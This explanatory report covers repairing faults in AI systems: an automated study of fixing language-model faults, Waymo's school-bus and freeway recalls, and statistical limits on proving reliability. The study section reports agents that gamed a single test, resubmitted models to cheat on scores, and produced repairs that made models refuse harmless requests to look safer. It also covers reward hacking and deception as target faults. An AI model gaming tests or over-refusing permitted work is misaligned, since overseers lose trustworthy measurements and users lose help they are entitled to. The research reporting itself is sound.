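Going from 60% to 90%, for example, closes 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. "Mitigated" therefore means reduced, sometimes not by much, since the best method for sycophancy left almost three quarters of the gap open.

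The repairs also worked on tests whose scores the agents had not tried to improve. For all ten faults, the model repaired with the top method scored better than the unrepaired model on a hidden test. The methods still worked when Chen and colleagues applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In open-ended audits, where another model invented situations to provoke the fault, the repaired models did better in almost every comparison.

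Using several tests was essential because agents that tried to improve only one learned to pass it without repairing the underlying fault. On a test of resistance to hidden instructions, these agents closed 70.9% of the gap. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on one related test and widened it by 11.9% on another.

### What the repairs cost

Chen and colleagues measured side effects with 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts that check whether a model follows exact instructions. They disqualified a method if the 95% confidence interval for any of these scores lay entirely below the original model's interval.

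General knowledge scores held steady or improved in eight of the ten cases, and mathematics scores in seven, although the repair for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults. On 200 prompts, a drop of that size means the model got at least 19 to 24 wrong that it had got right before the repair. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but chance would seldom lower all ten scores.

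The safety check missed these losses because it used so few prompts that it usually let a drop pass unless it exceeded about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged. In its public summary, Anthropic overstates this evidence by saying that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

Repairs can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which is an easy way for it to look safer. In a separate run, agents spent a week reducing ten safety problems at once in a model with 32 billion weights. The best accepted version scored 21.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. A rejected version scored 48.0 but refused harmless requests significantly more often. The researchers' checks rejected 73 versions, 69 of which had this problem.

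### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety to propose repairs. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults and had up to eight hours for each. On all seven, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

The conditions were very unequal because the people could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good that attempt is, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero. A few rounds of testing might have fixed this.

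In Anthropic's results for deception, the agents' advantage over humans depends heavily on which methods are compared. The agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%. But Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Both methods relied mainly on training the model to give the answer it would give without pressure.

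The result shows that cheap, repeated testing is a powerful way to find repairs. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Chen and colleagues do not claim that agents have better ideas than people who can run experiments, and the result does not show this.

### Repair without a diagnosis

The agents wrote down why they expected each method to work, but the scoring program checked only the repaired model's behaviour, so they didn't have to find which training examples or internal computations had caused the fault. Zeller's programmer finds the cause first and then makes one change, whereas the agents made many changes and kept those that improved the scores. This approach can succeed only if good tests for the fault already exist.

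Even on a good test, a model can score higher by luck. The monitoring programs detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score. None of the cheating attempts produced a method that the study reported as its best.

When success is harder to judge, a repair may only appear to work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers confident in a model that is still faulty. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this risk by choosing faults with public tests, but acknowledge that their results may not apply to faults without such tests.

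They also tried the approach on a much larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Both figures come from the kind of audit whose scores the agent was trying to improve, and they cover only the ten faults. The researchers did not test whether the repairs last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could change the same weights again.

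## Waymo's school-bus fault and its repair

In autumn 2025, Waymo tried to repair a fault that made its cars drive past stopped school buses. The cars kept doing it afterwards, and a year later NHTSA was still trying to find out why. A robotaxi company can test a repair in simulation, but it can only confirm in traffic that the failure is gone. Repairs to language models are quicker to check, because developers can score a repaired model on hundreds of prompts in a short time.

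This failure is defined unusually clearly. When a school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm, and a car that drives past while the arm is out has failed. All 50 states require vehicles to stop for the bus, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

### An old feature and a new release

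NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident that led to the federal investigation, which happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A driverless Waymo car came out of a side street next to a stopped school bus. It stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened its investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

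Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software has long had features that stop the car from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to clear the path.

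The filing doesn't describe what was wrong with the new predictions. They might, for example, have shown the bus pulling away while children were still boarding. The regression required both the old features and the new predictions, so an engineer who tested either one alone could have missed it.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in the rate at which cars passed buses with the stop arm out. A rise that follows one release narrows the search to what that release changed, much as `git bisect` does. On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. Every affected car received it between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises getting out of another vehicle's way over staying still for a school bus. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of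 which already had the repair.

As described, the repair changes the relative priority of two goals and may leave the car's predictions unchanged. This is sensible, because the car should stay still whatever the bus seems about to do. But wrong predictions could still lead to wrong movements in other ways.

The fault would have been hard to find by test driving. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 14 million miles in that time, or 1.2 million miles per citation. A test fleet of 100 cars, each covering 100 miles a day, would take about four months to drive 1.2 million miles. Simulated school-bus stops could reveal the fault much sooner, if someone thought to include them after a change to the prediction method.

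Waymo's account is evidence against the broad claim that nobody can debug a self-driving car. Its engineers traced a failure to one release and to an interaction between two functions, then changed the rule that allowed it. However, the account is the company's own, and although Waymo reports "successful validation", it does not mention replaying the recorded encounters with only this change to check that the cars remain stopped, which would complete the proof. The November release also contained other changes to behaviour around school buses, so even if the violations had stopped at once, outsiders could not have told which change had stopped them.

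### What the buses' cameras recorded

Waymo had an unusually good outside check on its driving in Austin, Texas, where the school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the camera system flags a possible violation, staff at the camera company review the video, and the district's police decide whether to send the vehicle's owner a citation.

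Waymo told the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district's lawyer replied in a letter of 20 November that five violations had occurred since then, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. These violations are weak evidence that the repair failed, because the rollout had only begun on 5 November and some or all of the cars may still have been running the old software.

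The next violations are harder to explain away because they came after the rollout ended. On 1 December, two weeks later, a Waymo car passed a bus loading students. The district's police chief told Fox Business, in *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025), that the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. Fox 7 Austin lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total for the school year to 24.

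In early December, the district had lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses of different makes. Waymo spent four hours there with two cars. The company called the session a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that it was checking how well its cars recognised the signals, which is separate from whether they gave way to priority vehicles. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed the session.

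The district also asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, had told KSAT that the November updates had raised performance "to a level better than human drivers" (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses*, 2025).

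That may be true, because human drivers pass school buses very often. By January, Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations that school year, so Waymo's 24 were about a third of one per cent. But these counts are hard to interpret without knowing how often each kind of driver met a stopped bus. The district's police instead compared Waymo with individual drivers, noting that about 98% of the people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, whose cars together meet far more buses than one person does. It does point to a real difference, though, since a fault in shared software can recur in any car in the fleet until someone removes it.

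The Austin figures are also too small to show how much the update helped. The cameras recorded 19 violations in roughly the first three months of the school year and five in the next eight weeks, which included the winter holidays.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

The last violation on Austin's list had a cause that the recall report doesn't mention. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

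The Waymo car then sent a question to the company's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

The worker's answer is a cause in Zeller's sense if the car would have stayed where it was after a "Yes", which seems likely. Other candidates are the software's failure to determine whether the signals were active, which made the car ask, and the design, which let one mistaken word override a correct stop. Waymo could train its staff better, show them clearer video, require a second opinion, or forbid the car to pass a bus while its own sensors detect a stop arm. Each repair would address a different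 part of the failure, and the last would work even when a person made a mistake.

The published facts also don't explain why the worker was wrong. The lights strobed, so a short or delayed clip might have shown them dark, but the stop arms were visible to the bus's cameras throughout. The NTSB is still investigating this incident and similar ones in Austin, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route.

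### Three explanations for the later incidents

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, called a recall query, into whether the repair was adequate in 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency reported that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the repair. It will also look for the causes of these later incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

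The repair may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks before the repair, while the period after it lasted almost a year and the fleet was growing. If there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the roughly 36 school weeks that followed, 60% would have come after the repair, but the weekly rate would have dropped from 2.2 to 0.8. The real numbers are not public. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny that draws on NHTSA's summary of the query, notes that the agency marked the total as confidential and listed only eight citations from Austin.

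The finding shows that cars with the new software kept failing in the same visible way. Three explanations are possible, and each would leave different traces in Waymo's records.

| Explanation | What the records would show | Repair it would call for |
|---|---|---|
| The same fault remained | The updated software still calculates that the car is blocking a priority vehicle, and the car moves for that reason | A more complete version of the November change |
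| Another fault had the same symptom | No such calculation; the software misses the lights or stop arm, for example, or treats the bus like an ordinary stop sign | A change to perception or to the rules for school buses |
| A human erred | The car stops and asks for help, gets a wrong answer and drives on | Better remote assistance, or limits on what it can override |

The January case fits the third explanation, though the car's need for help also points to a weakness in its software. Some evidence supports the second explanation as well. By 20 November, Austin had recorded 19 violations, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault behind its recall. That fault therefore does not explain at least seven of Austin's cases, unless Waymo had missed some or had not finished classifying them. Hafezizadeh also said that some cars passed without stopping at all, whereas the fault affected cars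 that had stopped or were stopping. Published evidence does not establish whether the original fault survived the update.

Most likely, several causes produced the same violation and the November update removed one of them. Waymo's diagnosis could then be correct even though its cars kept passing buses. Aghababaeyan and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to count faults in image classifiers, because similar failures can have different causes.

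Investigators could settle most of this with data that NHTSA has already asked for. In a letter of 3 December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency requested the following for each incident:

- the exact software version, which would show whether the car had the repair
- the time at which the car asked for remote help, and video of any help it received
- video from the car, matched in time with its planned path and the movements it predicted for other road users
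- a short explanation of the decision that led to the violation, with further perception and planning data where the video was not enough.

Engineers could then replay each encounter with a different answer from the remote worker, or a different prediction for the bus, and see whether the car stayed put.

The agency also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the number needed to compare Waymo with human drivers or the old software with the new. But the letter covered only incidents up to the letter's date, so the agency would have to make another request to cover most of the violations after the repair. Waymo's answers are not public, so outsiders cannot use them to check the company's diagnosis.

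In reply to the query, Waymo said it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March 2026". This is consistent with NHTSA's finding if most of the later incidents happened during the first winter. If true, the claim is also meaningful evidence, because Austin's cameras were catching about one Waymo car per school week in December and January. At that rate, going about 20 school weeks without a citation, from the end of March to early November, would be practically impossible by luck. But the claim is the company's own, and a citation requires a camera or a police officer, so it is weaker evidence for cities without cameras on their buses. Waymo has not said publicly which improvement ended the citations or which fault that improvement removed.

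### Keeping cars away from what they cannot handle

Waymo refused to take its cars off the road during Austin's school-bus hours, but in 2026 it used similar restrictions for two other faults. A company can impose such a restriction before it knows what caused a failure, and can easily check whether its cars are following it.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and kept going, so the fault lay in how the software responded to what it detected. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather controls and map changes that same day to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. It called this an interim remedy while it developed a final one. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS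 Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), carries the note "Remedy Not Supplied" and requires an amended report.

The quality of the forecasts and maps limited how well the interim remedy could work. In May, Waymo paused all service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

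According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed freeway lane. The next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it could identify and address the root causes.

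The report attributes the behaviour to the software "inappropriately prioritizing" other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first is a planning fault and the second is a perception fault, and the phrase "and/or" leaves open which affected each car. The update addressed both and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June.

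On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. A day later, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV told CBS News that the incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

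Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One covers closed freeway lanes and had no remedy yet, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other covers junctions where police direct traffic by hand. Waymo filed it after a collision in which one of its cars had obeyed an officer who was then hidden from view. Waymo had already finished the update for this recall on 6 November.

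| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | State of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | Installed before filing |
| Flooded roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | Restrictions only, final remedy in development |
| Freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | Restrictions first, software from 16 June |
| Closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | Restrictions only, final remedy in development |
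| Police directing traffic | November 2026 | 4,488 | Installed before filing |

The first three counts come from the recall reports. The November figure comes from Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Another press report, cited in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, gives 3,871, which is also the June total and may have been carried over. For the school-bus recall, RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) reports that 2,895 vehicles received the repair, 172 fewer than in Waymo's report, and doesn't explain the difference. None of these numbers measures how serious a fault was, because cars with the same software share its faults and the counts mostly follow the size of the fleet.

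Restrictions work best when a company can recognise the dangerous conditions in advance. A map can include planned roadworks, and a forecast can predict heavy rain, but neither shows that the police are about to slow the traffic on a freeway. To avoid that situation, Waymo had to stop using freeways altogether. This also prevents many trips that would have gone well, much as a filter can block good answers along with harmful ones. Koopman told The New York Times that the biggest loss would be access to airports, according to WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), though he welcomed the suspension. In Austin, the district's request would have taken Waymo's cars off the road for more than eight hours every school day.

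A restriction also leaves the fault in place, so the company again faces the question of whether the repair works when it wants to lift the restriction. Waymo decided on its own to lift one in June, and within five months its cars were back in a closed construction zone. In November, the DMV took over the decision for California. It will review the ban only when Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

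## Measuring reliability without knowing the causes of failure

A company can argue that a system is reliable by explaining each failure and showing that a repair removed the cause. It can also run the system many times and count the failures. Counting requires no knowledge of what happens inside the system, so it works on a trained network as well as on written code. The drawback is that rarer failures take more trials to measure.

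### The rule of three

Suppose a system completes *n* trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that still gives the record a 5% chance is the usual 95% upper bound:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0
p ≈ 3 ÷ n
```

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 3,000 trials without a failure, for example, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. It may be much lower, but the clean record alone is not enough to establish that.

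A failure during the test raises the bound without making the test useless.

| Failures in *n* trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ *n* |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ *n* |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ *n* |
| 3 | 7.8 ÷ *n* |

These bounds assume that the trials are independent, that the system stays the same throughout and that the test conditions match those of later use. The last assumption matters a great deal for cars. By Waymo's estimates, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a record without injury crashes in Phoenix is weak evidence that a car will be safe in San Francisco. The bounds also assume that testers recognise every failure. If they overlook a chatbot's wrong answers, it will seem more reliable than it is.

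### The miles needed to judge a driver

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

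A clean record of that length shows only that the cars are probably no worse than people. To show that they are better, engineers need enough miles to tell two rates apart:

```
miles = a × ((1.645 + z) ÷ (h − a))²
```

Here *h* is the human rate, *a* is the car's true rate, and 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence. *z* sets the chance that the test will detect the difference, which is 50% with *z* = 0 and 80% with *z* = 0.842. For a car with a death rate 20% below the human one, the formula gives 5 billion miles for a 50% chance and 11 billion for an 80% chance. Because the difference is squared, smaller improvements take many more miles to demonstrate. An improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles for an 80% chance.

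Less serious events happen more often, so they require far fewer miles.

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detection | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

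Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known, which makes these figures optimistic, because many crashes go unreported and the rate changes over time. It had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety by test driving alone before selling them.

The argument still has critics. In a December 2025 mailing-list exchange, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini defended the conclusion for cases where the only evidence is how far a car has driven without an accident. The calculation assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same.

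### Software that must almost never fail

The same problem had come up in aviation more than twenty years earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for over 1.1 million years before its first failure, and ten thousand copies running at once would take 114 years to produce a failure.

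Some engineers hoped to shorten the test with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures that programmers have found and repaired. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

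Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why fixing faults improves reliability more and more slowly. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. During tests of a military-style command and control system, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Data from other large systems suggested that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

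They also asked what a clean record predicts. For an observer with no prior opinion about a program, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing, after a clean period *t₀*, is:

```
t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)
```

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure and only a 10% chance of running another 9,000. To have a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, testers must first observe a billion. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, recommends statistical testing but also describes very high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate this way.

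Driving is a less extreme case. At 25 mph, the 2013 death rate for human driving was about one death per 3.7 million hours, while the usual target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A large robotaxi fleet can therefore collect meaningful evidence within a few years. Butler and Finelli also found an exception for systems that rarely receive an input but run quickly. If a program handles one input a day in service and engineers can test it ten times a second, reaching a similar target would take about 1.3 years of testing. Developers can likewise test a chatbot on many prompts at once, although someone still has to judge the answers.

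### Using evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian methods let them include that knowledge. Before testing, an assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, then revises those probabilities as results come in. But when there are very few failures, a careless starting assumption can determine the result.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for much less. The assessor states only the probability *θ* that the car already meets a strict goal, *g*. The method then assumes the worst about the remaining probability, which it places just above the limit *p* that the car has to stay below. For a record without deaths, the assessor reaches 95% confidence when:

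```
(θ ÷ (1 − θ)) × e^((p − g) × n) ≥ 19
```

The first part is the odds before testing, and the second is the factor by which *n* clean miles improve them. The required odds are 19 to 1, or 95%. Suppose *p* is the human death rate, *g* is a hundredth of it, and the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets the goal. The odds start at 9 to 1, so they must improve by a factor of only 2.1, which takes 69 million miles instead of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. If the assessor is only 10% confident, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the distance rises to 476 million miles.

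The reduction in road testing is only as justified as the 90% confidence it depends on. It is a strong claim to be 90% confident, before any road test, that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that support could come from simulation and from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can check by conventional methods. Littlewood and Strigini had warned that a very strong prior belief needs a scientific foundation, and that the success of a development method on earlier projects seldom provides one.

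### What an update does to the count

All these calculations describe one fixed version of a system. Strictly speaking, the count restarts from zero after an update, because the new version has no record of its own. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount. It seemed to them that the only way to be highly confident that a repair had introduced no new fault was to run the repaired program for a long time.

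Discarding all of the old record would also be wasteful, since most of the software is usually the same. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the record an assessor can keep. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim in the example above.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
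| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A doubt of 1% requires more than a quarter of the original test miles. At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the calculation assumes a 90% chance that the old version meets the strict goal but makes no separate assumption of this kind about the new one.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) apply a similar method to a car that moves from winter to summer driving. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 clean summer ones, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows. They keep the car's software fixed and leave updates for future work.

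Waymo's release with the school-bus fault was in wide use for about nine weeks, when the fleet was driving roughly two million miles a week. Even if nobody had died in those 18 million miles, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of about 17 deaths per 100 million miles, some fifteen times the human rate. But a large rise in injury crashes would have been visible within one release, because human drivers would have had about 68 over the same distance, by the benchmark that Waymo uses.

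### Waymo's crash comparison

In 2016, RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* warned that it might be impossible to measure safety accurately until many driverless cars were on the roads. Waymo's cars have since driven many of the necessary miles in paid service. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver through March, and its online safety hub lists 271.3 million through June. Most of the miles through June were in Phoenix (92 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82 million) and Los Angeles (67 million), with the rest in Austin and Atlanta.

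The hub compares crash rates for several outcomes, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

Waymo shows its own intervals in charts. The intervals in the table are rough calculations from the crash counts that Waymo's figures imply, and they treat the human benchmark as exact. The first interval is the widest because it is based on only about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. For injuries of any kind, there were about 183 crashes, compared with about 1,024 expected.

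The benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for the same counties. It includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo covers, and it excludes freeways. Waymo also gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. For both its own cars and human drivers, it counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, two vehicles in the benchmark have crashed, so counting the collision once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

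The least certain adjustment is for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the benchmark to match. Without the adjustment, the expected number of crashes with any reported injury would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction from 82% to 74%. The finding that Waymo has fewer of these crashes therefore does not depend on the adjustment. The other two benchmarks are not corrected for unreported crashes, so they probably make human drivers look safer than they are.

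The improvement also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes with pedestrians were 93% below the benchmark, and those with other vehicles at intersections were 96% below. Rear-end injury crashes, which account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, were only 48% below.

Outsiders can check much of this. Companies must report such crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo publishes its mileage, its benchmark data, and a list linking each crash to its outcome. Peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. The insurer Swiss Re found that over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury liability claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars. Insurance claims are a useful second source because they do not depend on police reports, but Swiss Re did the study with Waymo.

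This comparison has some weaknesses. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists it as unknown if it cannot obtain the report. Only three cases are confirmed, so a few missing reports could noticeably change the percentage, though two more confirmed cases would still leave a reduction of about 91%. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and doesn't adjust for the time of day. Some Waymo cars also travel empty, which lowers the number of people who could be injured, but airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag deployments is similar.

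The comparison's largest gaps are freeways, where Waymo says its mileage is still too limited for a statistical comparison, and dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus. The comparison also combines all software releases since the service began. Waymo argues correctly that separate figures for each release would be statistically weaker, but the combined figures describe past performance and cannot show that the newest release is as good. The company says it uses a separate process to decide whether a release is safe enough to deploy, and later checks that process against the crash record.

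### What the record cannot yet show about deaths

Waymo includes deaths in the category of serious injuries but does not list them separately. It says its cars have not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and simple arithmetic supports this. Even zero deaths in 271.3 million miles would give an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the national rate in 2013. The national rate is also a poor comparison for city streets, and Waymo advises against using it.

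The necessary distance depends on how much safer the cars are. If their death rate were 80% below the 2013 rate, driving about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that it is lower. At the recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027. This again assumes that the updates along the way don't make the cars worse.

Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is relevant, but it comes from the company's own simulator, and reconstructing crashes caused by human drivers does not reveal the kinds of crash that only a self-driving car would cause.

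### One correct answer from a chatbot

A language model's answers can vary between runs, so a single correct answer is very weak evidence that the model is reliable. If a model answers the same question correctly *n* times in a row, the 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate for that question is the *n*th root of 0.05. This bound is 5% after one correct answer, 74% after ten, and 95% after 59.

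Repetition matters even more for an agent that has to do the same job every day. If it succeeds in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%. Developers often report the chance of at least one success in several attempts, which in this example is almost 100% after eight. That figure is useful when someone can pick out the successful attempt, for instance by running a program's tests. It is less useful for an agent that books travel or issues refunds, because every attempt has consequences.

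Two agents with the same average score of 90% can differ in how consistently they succeed. Suppose one agent always succeeds at 90 of 100 tasks and always fails at the other ten, while another has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at any task. If each agent attempts every task eight times, the first will succeed all eight times on 90 tasks, but the second will do so on only about 43. The first agent's failures are also easier to reproduce and debug.

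Real agents seem to fall between these extremes. In τ-bench, a 2024 test in which agents deal with simulated customers, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run but fewer than 25% in all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved about 2% in all eight. GPT-4o is an old model, but consistency may have improved more slowly than average scores. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Stephan Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models on two benchmarks, including whether repeated runs gave the same result and whether small changes to a task caused failures. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

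### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A widely used chatbot can produce rare failures every day that never appear in testing. If 1,000 test prompts all receive safe answers, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.3% on the rate of harmful answers. At that rate, a chatbot answering a million prompts a day would give 3,000 harmful answers.

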